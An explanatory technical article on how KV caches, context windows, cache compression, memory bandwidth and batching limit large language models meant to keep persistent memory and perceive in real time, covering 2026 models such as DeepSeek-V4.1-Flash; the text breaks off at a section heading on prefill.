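# Hardware and context-window requirements for language models with persistent memory and real-time perception

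## What a deployed model stores during and between calls

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and often on images and sound as well. Training produces billions of numbers, called the model's weights. The developer then runs the model on servers and sells access to it. A person types into a chat window, or another program sends a request over the internet (an API call), and the model produces a reply. Once the model is deployed, its weights normally stay fixed, and they are the same for every user.

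This works well for single questions. It works less well for an assistant that can do most of what a person can do, remembers months of working with someone, and watches and listens while things happen. Such a system is usually called general, stateful and multimodal. Whether it would need different chips, much longer inputs or something else depends on what a model holds in memory while it answers and what remains afterwards.

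### One request, from arrival to reply

*A model remembers nothing* (Batitskaia, 2026) describes a short chat about web design. The user asks how to centre an element on a page, then asks for another method, then asks which method suits old browsers. The request that reaches the server at that point contains all three questions, both earlier answers and a standing instruction from the application's developer.

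Software first cuts the model's input into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. A token can be a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a slice of sound. For Gemini models, Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters per token, or 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens.

Then comes prefill, the stage in which the model processes its input. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its own weights to transform the lists, and in most designs the layers also contain attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on the tokens before it. From each token's list, an attention layer computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what would be relevant to this token, the key encodes what the token has to offer to later ones, and the value is the information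 it passes on. To update token *i*, the layer multiplies that token's query with the key of every token *j* up to and including *i*, converts the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* a*ᵢⱼ* v*ⱼ*, where a*ᵢⱼ* = softmax*ⱼ*(q*ᵢ* · k*ⱼ* / √d)

Here d is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns scores into shares. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with different weights.

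Batitskaia extracted the shares from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. The test text was the first line of a nursery rhyme, an unrelated sentence, and the first line again without its last word, "lamb". The model gave "lamb" a probability of 85% as the next word, and one head in the twelfth of its 24 layers placed 98% of its attention on the earlier "lamb". Only six of the 24 layers compute such shares. The other 18 use linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a memory of fixed size.

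In a standard attention layer, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new tokens arrive, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The server therefore stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. By the end of prefill, the cache has an entry for every input token in every such layer.

Decode, the stage that produces the answer, follows prefill. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one and feeds it back as input. The model then uses the new token's query to attend over the whole cache, adds the token's key and value to the cache, and computes the next set of probabilities. Prefill can process many tokens in parallel because all the input is available at the start, but decode must finish each step before beginning the next.

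Both stages run on AI chips. The chip's arithmetic units do the calculations, which engineers count in FLOP, single operations on numbers with a decimal point. The weights and the caches sit beside the arithmetic units in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the chip can read from HBM. One copy of the weights serves many users at once, but every conversation needs its own KV cache. When the reply is complete, the server either frees the cache's memory for someone else or saves the cache for a while in case the user writes again.

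### Why a chat seems continuous

The model appears to remember earlier messages because the application sends them again. Batitskaia, citing the documentation for Anthropic's Claude models, describes the API as stateless, meaning that each request has to contain the full history. A developer can therefore invent the history by writing the model's earlier replies by hand. Claude carries on from these replies as if it had produced them, because it has no other record to compare them with.

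Message threads, which Anthropic was testing in December 2026, are a partial exception. Anthropic's server holds the conversation for about five minutes after the last response, and the developer sends only the new message. This reduces the data sent over the network, but as Batitskaia points out, the server still assembles the whole conversation and passes it to the model each time.

Restoring a saved cache removes more of the work, because the model can skip prefill for text it has already processed. The reply comes sooner and costs less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.20 per million tokens read from a cache. The cache stores only the result of processing the earlier text, so restoring it gives the model no information that it would not get from reading the text again.

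Applications add other kinds of memory. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains that, on paid plans with code execution switched on, the chat application summarises earlier messages when a conversation nears its limit (compaction) and preserves the full history for Claude to refer to. The application's projects feature searches a user's documents and loads only the relevant parts. All of this is persistent state (information from earlier use that still affects later behaviour), and it is stored outside the weights. Customers cannot store it in the weights of some models. For example, OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) for GPT-6 Astra.

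An assistant can recall last week's conversations even if its model's weights retain nothing from them, because the system also includes files and databases, which may be ordinary software.

### Context windows in late 2026

An application can resend only as much as fits in the model's context window. Gartenberg's *What is a long context window?*, a Google post from the launch of Gemini 1.5, defines the window as the number of tokens a model can process at once. The leading developers have converged on about a million tokens.

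OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Sonnet 5.5* each list a million, as does the company's help page for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 also has a million, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens for the two strongest Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon.

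| Model | Advertised limit, in tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 million | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 million | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 million | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | 1,048,576 (input) | Firebase |

*MosaicKV* (Qiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the current range of context windows at 1 to 10 million tokens, and these models are at the bottom of that range.

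A model's advertised context window has to hold both the input and the output. OpenAI caps the input to GPT-6 Astra at 922,000 tokens and the output at 128,000, which add up to the advertised window. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* advertises outputs of up to a million tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon. Those tokens may also count toward the model's context window, since input, reasoning and output all share one window in its sibling Argon, as 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* for the Chinese technology site DoNews.

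The limit also depends on the product around the model. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a million tokens in Anthropic's chat application and 500,000 in the company's Claude Cowork application. Claude Sonnet 5 has a million in Cowork, but the software compacts the conversation at 500,000. Long prompts can also cost more per token. OpenAI doubles the input price for an entire GPT-6 Astra request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens.

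A million tokens is about 600,000 to 800,000 English words by Google's rule of thumb, or several long novels. According to Firebase, one request to Gemini 4 can hold at most about 8.4 hours of audio, 60 minutes of video without sound, or 45 minutes of video with sound. A system that kept everything it saw in its context window at that level of detail would run out of room within an hour. These figures are upper limits on what fits, and models often stop working reliably at shorter lengths.

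### General, stateful and multimodal as tests

Each of the three words is so loosely defined that a vendor could apply it to almost any current product. The words become useful once each has a test that a product can fail.

"General" means competent across the tasks that a person can do. Current models are competent at many of these tasks, but unevenly. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether a paying client would accept AI work on real freelance projects, it scores 41.3%, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. In RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9% between the same two models. This first test of generality doesn't cover memory or speed. It affects hardware indirectly, insofar as more capable models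 are larger or use more tokens to reason before they answer.

An assistant is "stateful" if its later sessions benefit from earlier ones. One test is to give the same job in June to two copies of an assistant, one that did a related job in March and a fresh one. If the experienced copy is no faster, makes the same mistakes and asks the same questions, whatever it has stored is little more than an archive. Text files, saved caches and changed weights all count as state if they make the June job go better, but a long transcript that the assistant never uses does not.

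"Multimodal" here means seeing, hearing and acting at a human's pace and accuracy, a much stricter requirement than accepting image files. GPT-6 Astra accepts text and images but not audio or video. Claude Fable 5.2 also accepts text and images. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon accept recorded video and sound, but Google offers separate Gemini Live models for live conversation, built on its faster and cheaper Flash line.

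Pace depends on both the delay before an answer starts and the speed at which the model then generates it, and a model can be slow on one and fast on the other. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, takes about 232 seconds to reach the first token of its answer and then produces 103 tokens per second. That is many times faster than anyone talks, but the delay is too long for most conversations. Presumably most of the wait is reasoning, so a lower setting would shorten it but reduce quality somewhat. A fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Even if that speedup applied to the whole delay, an answer would still take more than a minute and a half to start. For now, the models that do best on the first test generally can't keep up with a speaker.

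### Capacity, bandwidth, compute and use

Whether a chip can handle a million tokens of context depends on four separate requirements, all of which the system must meet. Measurements by Qiang and colleagues, who work on shrinking KV caches, help separate these requirements because most of the measurements concern one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion weights.

Memory must have enough capacity to hold both the model's weights and its KV cache. With this model, eight simultaneous conversations of a million tokens each need 1 TB of KV cache, 64 times the size of the weights. Each conversation needs about 128 GB, more than an 80 GB chip such as Nvidia's A800 can hold.

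Memory bandwidth determines how quickly the chip can read what it stores. For each token it generates, the chip reads the whole cache again, about 32 GB in a conversation of 256,000 tokens. An A800 profiled on this case was using 90.5% of its memory bandwidth but only 10.35% of its CUDA cores, its general-purpose arithmetic units. The second figure excludes the tensor cores, which multiply matrices. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would have helped very little. At a million tokens, attention took 97.9% of the time between one output token and the next.

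Remedies for one of these problems can leave the other untouched or make it worse. Quest, an earlier sparse attention method, computes attention for each new token over only the most relevant blocks of the cache, which greatly reduces the amount of data read. It saves no space, because any block might become relevant at a later step, so the full cache has to stay in memory. Moving the cache to the server's ordinary memory frees room on the chip, but decode then has to wait for slow transfers.

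Compute, meaning whether the chip can do the arithmetic in time, matters most in prefill. A model performs roughly two FLOP per weight for each token it processes, so a million-token prompt requires about 16 quadrillion FLOP from an 8-billion-weight model. Attention adds work that, in prefill, grows with the square of the prompt's length. A system that processes live video and audio must also do this arithmetic as fast as the input arrives.

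The last requirement, use, is that the model does something worthwhile with what it has stored and read, and no hardware specification covers it. In one experiment, Qiang and colleagues directly combined two kinds of compression, letting the model consult only the most relevant tenth of the token blocks, as Quest does, and discarding 70% of the numbers within each cache entry. This reduced both storage and reading, but accuracy on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, fell by 82.8% compared with selecting blocks alone. Their finished system, which chooses what to discard separately for each entry, cut memory use to a third with an average accuracy loss of 1.76%.

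## How much memory each token of context takes

The size of a KV cache depends mainly on how a model's designers arrange its attention layers and how precisely they store the cached numbers, so a bigger model can need less memory per token than a smaller one. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 128 GB of cache for a million tokens, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2026, needs less than 1 GB despite having 552 billion weights in its main network.

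Sizes below are in decimal units, so 1 KB is 1,000 bytes, 1 GB is a billion bytes and 1 TB is a trillion. Engineers often count 1,024 bytes to the kilobyte instead. The Llama-3.1-8B cache is 131 GB in decimal units.

### The standard formula

In the original form of attention, every head in every layer adds its own key and value to the cache for each token. Counting them gives the size of the cache:

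bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) derives the formula from the model's structure, and *MCF* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula.

Llama 1 65B, which Meta released in February 2023, is the starting point of three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), a post on a software company's blog. The model has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Every key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

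2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes

At 2.6 MB per token, a million tokens would take 2.6 TB, about 20 times as much as the weights. This did not matter much at the time, because the model's context window held only 2,048 tokens, which took 5.4 GB.

Before FlashAttention was introduced in 2022, attention scores took more memory than the cache in a long context. Standard code computed a score for every pair of tokens in the prompt and held the whole table in memory. With a million tokens, 64 heads and 2 bytes per score, the table for a single layer takes 128 TB. FlashAttention avoids holding the full table, which left the cache as the main use of memory in a long context.

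*Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) tested the formula on three models of about 7 billion weights, all run on one 16 GB chip. The measured caches matched the predictions and ranged from 57 KB to 524 KB per token. The gap between models grew to as much as 22 times when measured per sentence, because the models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Memory per token is therefore only a rough guide to how much memory a page of text takes.

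A server can also set aside more memory than the formula requires. Singh cites measurements showing that older serving software left 60 to 80% of its cache memory unusable because it reserved one long stretch for each conversation in advance. Current software allocates memory in small blocks as the conversation grows and wastes less than 4%.

Regrouping the formula as three.dev does shows what designers can change. If an entry is the data one token leaves in one layer, the cache per token is the product of four factors: entries per token, layers that store entries, numbers per entry, and bytes per number. For Llama 1 65B, these are 1 × 80 × 16,384 × 2. Designers have found ways to reduce all four factors, but the cache still grows in proportion to the context.

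### Fewer numbers in each entry

Each of the 64 heads in a Llama 1 layer has its own keys and values. Multi-query attention, proposed in 2019, keeps a separate query for each head but has all heads in a layer share one key and one value. This divides the size of the cache by the number of heads, with some loss of quality. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compromise called grouped-query attention, which divides the heads into groups that each share a key and a value.

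Ainslie and colleagues started from Google's T5 XXL model. They averaged the key and value weights within each group of attention heads, then trained the altered model for 5% as long as the original training. The original model scored an average of 47.2 on tests of summarising, translating and answering questions. The average was 47.1 with eight groups and 46.6 with a single shared key and value. The time per sample fell from 1.51 seconds to 0.28 with eight groups and 0.24 with one, so eight groups gave most of the speedup with very little loss in score. The longest inputs were only 2,048 tokens, and the researchers called their measure of summary quality flawed, so the result doesn't establish that the loss stays this small at a million tokens.

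Llama 2 70B has the same 80 layers and 64 query heads as Llama 1 65B, but it splits the query heads into eight groups with one key-value head each. The formula therefore gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, an eighth of the figure for Llama 1 65B. Most later Llama models also have eight key-value heads. Llama 3.1 405B needs more memory, 516 KB per token, because it has 126 layers.

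*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's different approach, multi-head latent attention. Each layer multiplies the token's internal list of numbers by a learned matrix to produce a much shorter list, the latent vector, which the server stores instead of the keys and values. Each head still has its own key and value, which other learned matrices can compute from this vector. Training adjusts all of these matrices together, so the vector comes to hold the information the heads need.

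In DeepSeek-V3 the latent vector has 512 numbers, and a further 64 encode the token's position. The vector serves for both keys and values, so the 2 at the front of the formula disappears. *KV-LTM* (2026), a paper on saving caches as long-term memory, writes out the sum for 61 layers and 2 bytes per number:

61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, nearly ten times as many as Llama 2 70B, but its cache takes less than a quarter as much memory per token.

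The saving depends on the software storing the compressed form. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model of the same design, *KV-LTM* gives 31,104 bytes per token. But *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) found that one mode of Transformers, a widely used library for running models, rebuilds the keys and values of all 16 heads and exposes 138,240 numbers per token. At 2 bytes each, those numbers would take 276 KB, almost nine times the compressed size and about twice what Llama-3.1-8B needs.

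### Fewer bits per number

The calculations so far assume 2 bytes (16 bits) per number. Storing the numbers less precisely (quantization) saves memory in any of these designs. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the cache.

Four bits allow only 16 codes, so the format matters. *BitDecoding-FP4* (Du, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's NVFP4 format, which divides the numbers into blocks of 16. Each stored value can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and each block shares one 8-bit scale factor. The software sets this factor so that the largest number in the block becomes 6. Including the scale factor, the format takes 4.5 bits per number.

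Suppose the largest number in a block is 3. The scale is then 0.5, and a neighbouring value of 0.4 becomes 0.8, rounds to 1 and comes back as 0.5, which is a tolerable error. If the largest number is 30, however, the scale rises to 5, and every number smaller than 1.25 rounds to zero. Keys tend to have such outliers, always in the same few positions of the list, and they can ruin the blocks that contain them.

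Du and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy on seven tests of long documents, mathematics, coding and science. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 67.7 points with a 16-bit cache and 59.2 with a plain NVFP4 cache. On a test of finding facts planted in long text, its score fell from 96.3 to 80.0. Larger models lost less, but GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion weights, still lost about 5 points on long-document tests.

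Most of this loss was avoidable. Before storing a key, their method subtracts a precomputed average, applies a rotation that spreads any remaining outlier over the whole list, and tries two scales for each block to see which gives the smaller error. They also wanted the chip to do attention arithmetic in 4 bits, but in a long context most tokens receive a tiny share of the attention. In nearly 90% of blocks, the scale for these shares rounded to zero, so the model ignored those tokens completely. Multiplying the shares by a constant and rescaling the smallest ones fixed most of this problem.

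With all the corrections, Qwen3-4B averaged 67.3, within half a point of the 16-bit cache. It also beat a standard 8-bit cache, which scored 66.2, while using about half the memory. The rounding method can apparently matter more than the number of bits kept. The results carried over to Hy4-preview, a Tencent model with 770 billion weights and latent attention. Its cache for a million tokens shrank from about 97 GB to 37 GB, and no score on the three tests fell by more than 0.12 points.

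Below 4 bits the losses grow quickly. *Kitty* (2025) tested KIVI, an earlier quantization method, on two 8-billion-weight models. A 4-bit cache did almost no harm, but a 2-bit cache lowered scores by 15 points on one model and 10 on the other. *MixKVQ* (2025) applied KIVI to another 8-billion-weight model, trained to reason at length, and the average score fell from 53.8 to 49.2 at 4 bits and 43.1 at 2 bits. With KVQuant, a different method, the 2-bit average fell to 9.6, which left the model almost unusable. The two papers may disagree about 4 bits because small errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, but their models and tests differ in other ways too.

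### Fewer entries than tokens: DeepSeek-V4

All of these designs store one entry per token in every layer. The simplest way to store fewer entries is to discard some. A sliding window, for example, keeps only the most recent tokens. Mistral 7B has a window of about 4,000 tokens, and in the comparison of 7-billion-weight models it could retrieve a planted key only up to about that distance. Singh describes more selective methods that drop the tokens least likely to be attended to later, and some match the full cache's average scores with a quarter of the entries. But the deletion is permanent, so the model can't answer questions that depend on a dropped detail.

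*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes models that merge neighbouring tokens instead of dropping them. The company released two V4 models in April, Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, and the smaller Flash. Both have a context window of a million tokens. Most of their layers alternate between two kinds of attention, which merge tokens at very different rates.

**Compressed sparse attention** turns every 4 tokens into one entry. The layer first computes a candidate entry of 512 numbers for each token, along with a list of 512 weights that determine how much each of those numbers should count. It then takes a weighted average over eight tokens, the four in the current group and the four before them:

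entry*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* s*ⱼ* ⊙ c*ⱼ*, for tokens *j* = 4*i* − 4 to 4*i* + 3

Here c*ⱼ* is the candidate from token *j*, s*ⱼ* is its list of shares, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number. A softmax makes the eight shares add up to one separately at each of the 512 positions, so one token can supply most of some parts of the entry while its neighbours supply the rest. Each token has two candidates, one for its own group's entry and one for the next group's, so consecutive entries overlap and a phrase that crosses a boundary is not split. The entry acts as both key and value.

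A million tokens leave 250,000 entries per layer, still a lot to read for each new token. The layer therefore adds a small search mechanism, the indexer. Every entry has a second, shorter key of 128 numbers just for searching. The new token *t* produces 64 short queries, and the indexer scores each earlier entry *s* as follows:

score*ₜₛ* = Σ*ₕ* w*ₜₕ* · max(0, q*ₜₕ* · k*ₛ*)

The weights w*ₜₕ* determine how much each query *h* counts for this token. The layer then runs ordinary attention over the highest-scoring entries, 1,024 in Pro and 512 in Flash. As with Quest, the selection reduces how much data is read but not how much is stored, so the fourfold saving in storage comes entirely from the merging.

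**Heavily compressed attention** merges every 128 tokens (roughly 90 English words, by Google's rule of thumb) into one entry, without overlap. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the layer to attend to all of them without an indexer.

Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens unmerged in a sliding window. A token can't attend to the merged entry for its own group, because that entry would contain information from later tokens. Without the window, a token in a heavily compressed layer would be unable to attend to as many as 127 of the most recent tokens, which are usually the most relevant.

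Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the model alternates methods between layers because different layers attend in different ways, and a single method would waste capacity. Alternating also gives the model two views of the same history. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, points out the drawback that older text loses some token-level detail, more so in the heavily compressed layers.

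The cache size follows from these settings. Pro has 30 layers of the first kind and 31 of the second, according to the arithmetic published by vLLM, an open-source project for serving models. Of the 512 numbers in an entry, 448 take 8 bits and the 64 that encode position take 16, for a total of 576 bytes. The search key adds 64 bytes at 4 bits per number. A compressed sparse layer thus needs 640 bytes for every 4 tokens, or 160 per token, and a heavily compressed layer needs 576 for every 128, or 4.5 per token:

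30 × 160 + 31 × 4.5 ≈ 4,940 bytes

The scale factors add a little more. The compressed sparse layers make up half the network but hold about 97% of the cache. DeepSeek-AI puts the total at 10% of the cache of the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and Flash's total at 7%.

### Fewer layers that store anything: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

After the numbers per entry, the bits per number and the number of entries, the remaining factor in cache size is the number of layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) lets most layers read a cache written by an earlier layer. Its attention design, CSA2, assigns each layer one of three modes when the model is built.

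A layer in Full mode computes its own entries and search keys, stores them, scores them against the new token and selects the best 512.

In Reindex mode, a layer reuses the entries and search keys of the most recent Full layer instead of storing its own. It searches them with its own query, so it can select a different 512 entries.

A layer in Reuse mode also skips the search and attends to the 512 entries that the most recent Full or Reindex layer selected. It still has its own attention query, so it can weigh those entries differently and extract different information.

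The model has 40 layers. The first two use only a sliding window. The next 18 merge tokens in pairs and form three groups of six, each with one Full layer followed by five Reuse layers. The last 20 form five groups of four. The first of these groups begins with a Full layer, the other four begin with a Reindex layer, and the rest are Reuse layers. These 20 layers share a single cache with one entry per token. The model computes this cache from the output of the 20th layer, so most of the prompt can also skip the last 20 layers.

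So only four of the 40 layers write to the long-term cache. Three of them store half an entry per token and the fourth stores a whole entry, for a total of 2.5 entries per token, compared with about 7.7 in V4-Pro. The cache is smaller because so few layers write to it, even though DeepSeek now merges tokens only in pairs or not at all, rather than in groups of 4 and 128.

The other saving is a 4-bit cache. The format is close to NVFP4, with blocks of 16 numbers and an 8-bit scale for each. An entry of 512 numbers takes 256 bytes plus 32 for the scales, and its search key takes 64 plus 4. Together that makes 356 bytes:

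2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token

A million tokens take up 0.89 GB in what DeepSeek calls the global cache, the part that grows with the context. This figure leaves out the sliding windows, in which every layer holds the last 128 tokens at 8 bits per number. The windows take up at most about 2.6 MB before scale factors (40 layers × 128 tokens × 512 numbers), however long the conversation gets, which is the same amount Llama 1 65B needs for a single token. They are negligible at a million tokens, but take up more room than the global cache in a conversation of fewer than about 3,000 tokens.

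### What DeepSeek's compression costs in quality

The loss from compression is harder to measure in V4.1-Flash than in a quantized Qwen3, because nobody can simply switch V4.1-Flash's compression off for comparison. DeepSeek-AI calls the effect of the 4-bit cache marginal. The model already worked with rounded entries in the later stages of training, so it could learn to tolerate them. The developers kept the sliding windows at 8 bits because these proved more sensitive.

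Du and colleagues are sceptical of this approach because it relies on training to compensate for the errors without removing their causes. In their own experiments, plain 4-bit caches badly degraded the training of reasoning models, but they used other models and different software. Comparing V4.1-Flash with the same model trained with a 16-bit cache would settle the matter.

Benchmark scores are weaker evidence. Before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash scored 74.1 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with short questions, compared with 68.3 for V4-Flash. On LongBench-V2, which uses long documents, it scored 45.2 compared with 44.7, well behind V4-Pro at 51.5. We would expect a large gain on short questions and almost none on long documents if the smaller cache hurt performance on long documents. But V4.1-Flash also fell from V4-Flash's 85.7 to 80.2 on MGSM, a set of short maths problems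 in several languages, where cache size should hardly matter. V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many weights as V4-Flash and was trained on about 40% more data, so the scores can't isolate the effect of the cache. Raschka makes the same point about V4, whose reported savings are for a whole model in which DeepSeek changed many things at once.

V4.1-Flash scores about as well as its predecessor on long documents with a quarter of the cache. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that errors in selecting cache entries may still hurt the model in situations it hasn't tested. An assistant with months of history would probably run into some such situations, since it may have to find one old detail that wasn't marked as important when the model stored it.

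### The range across models

The table covers models with known designs, using either the formula or the developers' own figures. The V3.2 and V4-Flash rows are three.dev's figures converted to decimal units, and the V4-Pro row is the sum calculated above.

| Model | Main way of saving memory | Bytes per token | GB per million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | None | 2,621,440 | 2,621 | three.dev |
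| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query attention | 516,096 | 516 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | Grouped-query attention | 327,680 | 328 | three.dev |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Grouped-query attention | 131,072 | 131 | *KV-LTM* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent attention | 70,272 | 70.3 | Zhao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Latent attention, 8-bit cache | about 48,100 | 48.1 | three.dev |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Merged tokens, 8-bit cache | about 4,900 | 4.9 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
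| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Merged tokens, 8-bit cache | about 3,500 | 3.5 | three.dev |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Caches shared across layers, 4-bit cache | 890 | 0.89 | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |

Several of these models have context windows far below a million tokens, so their last figures are estimates of what the design would need at that length, rather than of actual use. The rows for Llama 1 through Llama 3.1 and for DeepSeek-V3 assume 16-bit storage. A good 4-bit cache would reduce their memory figures by a factor of about 3.5.

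The table omits the strongest closed models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish context windows and prices, but mostly not the layer counts, entry sizes and number formats that the formula requires. Their developers know the same techniques and have good reason to use them, so a figure near the top of the table is unlikely for a model sold with a million-token window. The range is hard to narrow much further. Among open models from 2026, Hy4-preview with a 16-bit cache needs about a hundred times as much memory for a million tokens as V4.1-Flash, so an outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

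## How memory bandwidth and compute limit speed

A large cache slows the model as well as taking up memory. Memory bandwidth limits decode speed, while the chip's arithmetic speed usually limits prefill. Prefill time also grows faster with length than decode time does.

### The lower bound on decode time

To produce one token, a model such as Llama uses every one of its weights, so the chip has to read them all from memory. It also has to read the user's cache. A step can't finish before the chip has read everything:

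time per step ≥ (bytes of weights + bytes of cache) / memory bandwidth

Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCache*, calculate how context length affects speed for a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a million-token window, running on one Nvidia H100. The weights take about 16 GB and the chip reads about 3 TB per second. With 5,000 tokens of context, the cache adds only 0.6 GB and each new token takes about 5 ms. With 500,000 tokens, the cache is about 60 GB and each new token takes about 25 ms, so a 100-token answer takes 2.5 seconds instead of half a second. That is also about the most context the chip can hold, since Singh calculates that an H100 runs out of memory at 488,000 tokens with this model.

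The chip does about two FLOP per weight, so with 2-byte weights it does about one FLOP for each byte it reads. An H100 could do 295 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. With a single user, its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, however good the software is. Grouped-query attention with eight query heads per group uses them slightly better, because the chip then does 8 FLOP per byte.

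For very long contexts, length trades off against speed because context length multiplied by tokens per second can't exceed memory bandwidth divided by cache size per token. For Llama-3-70B on the bandwidth of one H100, Singh puts this limit at 10.2 million. At a million tokens of context, that allows at most about 10 tokens per second, and the time to read the weights lowers this further. Spreading the model over several chips raises the limit because each chip reads its share in parallel.

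### Where the cache overtakes the weights

At some length, the chip reads as many bytes of cache as of weights:

crossover length = bytes of weights / (users × bytes of cache per token)

For the 8-billion-weight Llama with one user, the crossover length, at which the cache and the weights account for equal amounts of the data read, is 16.06 GB divided by 131,072 bytes per token, or about 122,500 tokens. At any length *s*, the cache's share of the data read is *s* / (*s* + crossover length), which is 89% at a million tokens.

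The crossover also determines how much a smaller cache speeds up decode. Singh considers Llama-3-70B at 128,000 tokens with a 2-bit cache, an eighth of the usual size. With one user, most of the data read is weights, so the smaller cache makes each step only 1.25 times as fast. With 32 users, each step is 4.8 times as fast. Papers that assume different numbers of users can therefore correctly report very different speedups from the same compression method.

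### Serving many users at once

A server normally produces tokens for many users in the same step, which engineers call batching. The chip reads the weights once and applies them to every user's latest token. But it has to read each user's cache separately, so the crossover length falls in proportion to the number of users. Singh gives these figures, all for 16-bit weights and caches:

| Model | 1 user | 8 users | 32 users |
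|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 122,500 | 15,300 | 3,800 |
| Llama-3-70B | 427,200 | 53,400 | 13,400 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1,570,000 | 196,200 | 49,000 |

In the earlier example of an 8-billion-weight model on an H100, serving 32 users with 5,000 tokens each means reading 16 GB of weights and 21 GB of caches per step, which takes 12 ms. That is roughly twice as long as a step for one user, but it produces 32 tokens instead of one, so total output is about 14 times as high. If the users have 100,000 tokens each, only four users' caches fit in memory. A step then takes 23 ms, compared with 10 ms for one user, and total output is only 1.7 times as high.

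Long contexts reduce the benefit of batching because users share a smaller fraction of the memory reads and fewer users fit on the chip. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an 80 GB H100 running a Qwen model with 32 billion weights can serve about 50 users with 2,000 tokens each but only one with 100,000. The server in *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), a paper on speeding up sparse attention, had room for six requests at 128,000 tokens but only two at 195,000.

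Qiang and colleagues report that attention takes 84.7% of decode time at 128,000 tokens and 97.9% at a million. The formula gives only 51% and 89% for a single user, but 89% and 98.5% for eight users, which is much closer. The paper cites the reported shares right after an example with eight simultaneous conversations, so they probably describe a similar batch.

Other users can also slow a conversation down by submitting long prompts. Park and Hwu (2026), in *AttentionIndex*, had a server generate text for four users with 32,000 tokens each, then sent it a new prompt of 917,000 tokens. Over the next 512 tokens, each of the four users waited an average of 231 ms per token, or about four tokens per second.

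### More than one token per step

Memory bandwidth limits how quickly a model can run each step, but one step can yield several tokens. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one step. Checking takes little longer than generating a single token, since the chip reads the weights and cache once either way and has spare compute. The main model keeps the proposed tokens up to the first mistake, which it corrects, so the text is as good as if it had generated every token itself.

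LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post on running that model, reports 540 tokens per second for one user on four Nvidia B200 chips. Each step produced 3.3 tokens on average, so the system completed about 164 steps per second, or roughly 6 ms per step.

Yao and colleagues have the main model draft tokens using a compressed cache, then check them against the full cache, which stays in the server's ordinary memory. The model typically accepts 25 to 40 tokens per check, and the server's total output rises by up to four times. The check matters because small errors accumulate. Without it, when the cache was compressed to a quarter of its size, each token was only about 2% less likely than with the full cache, but the share of answers in a valid format on a programming task fell almost to zero.

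### Why prefill grows with the square of the length

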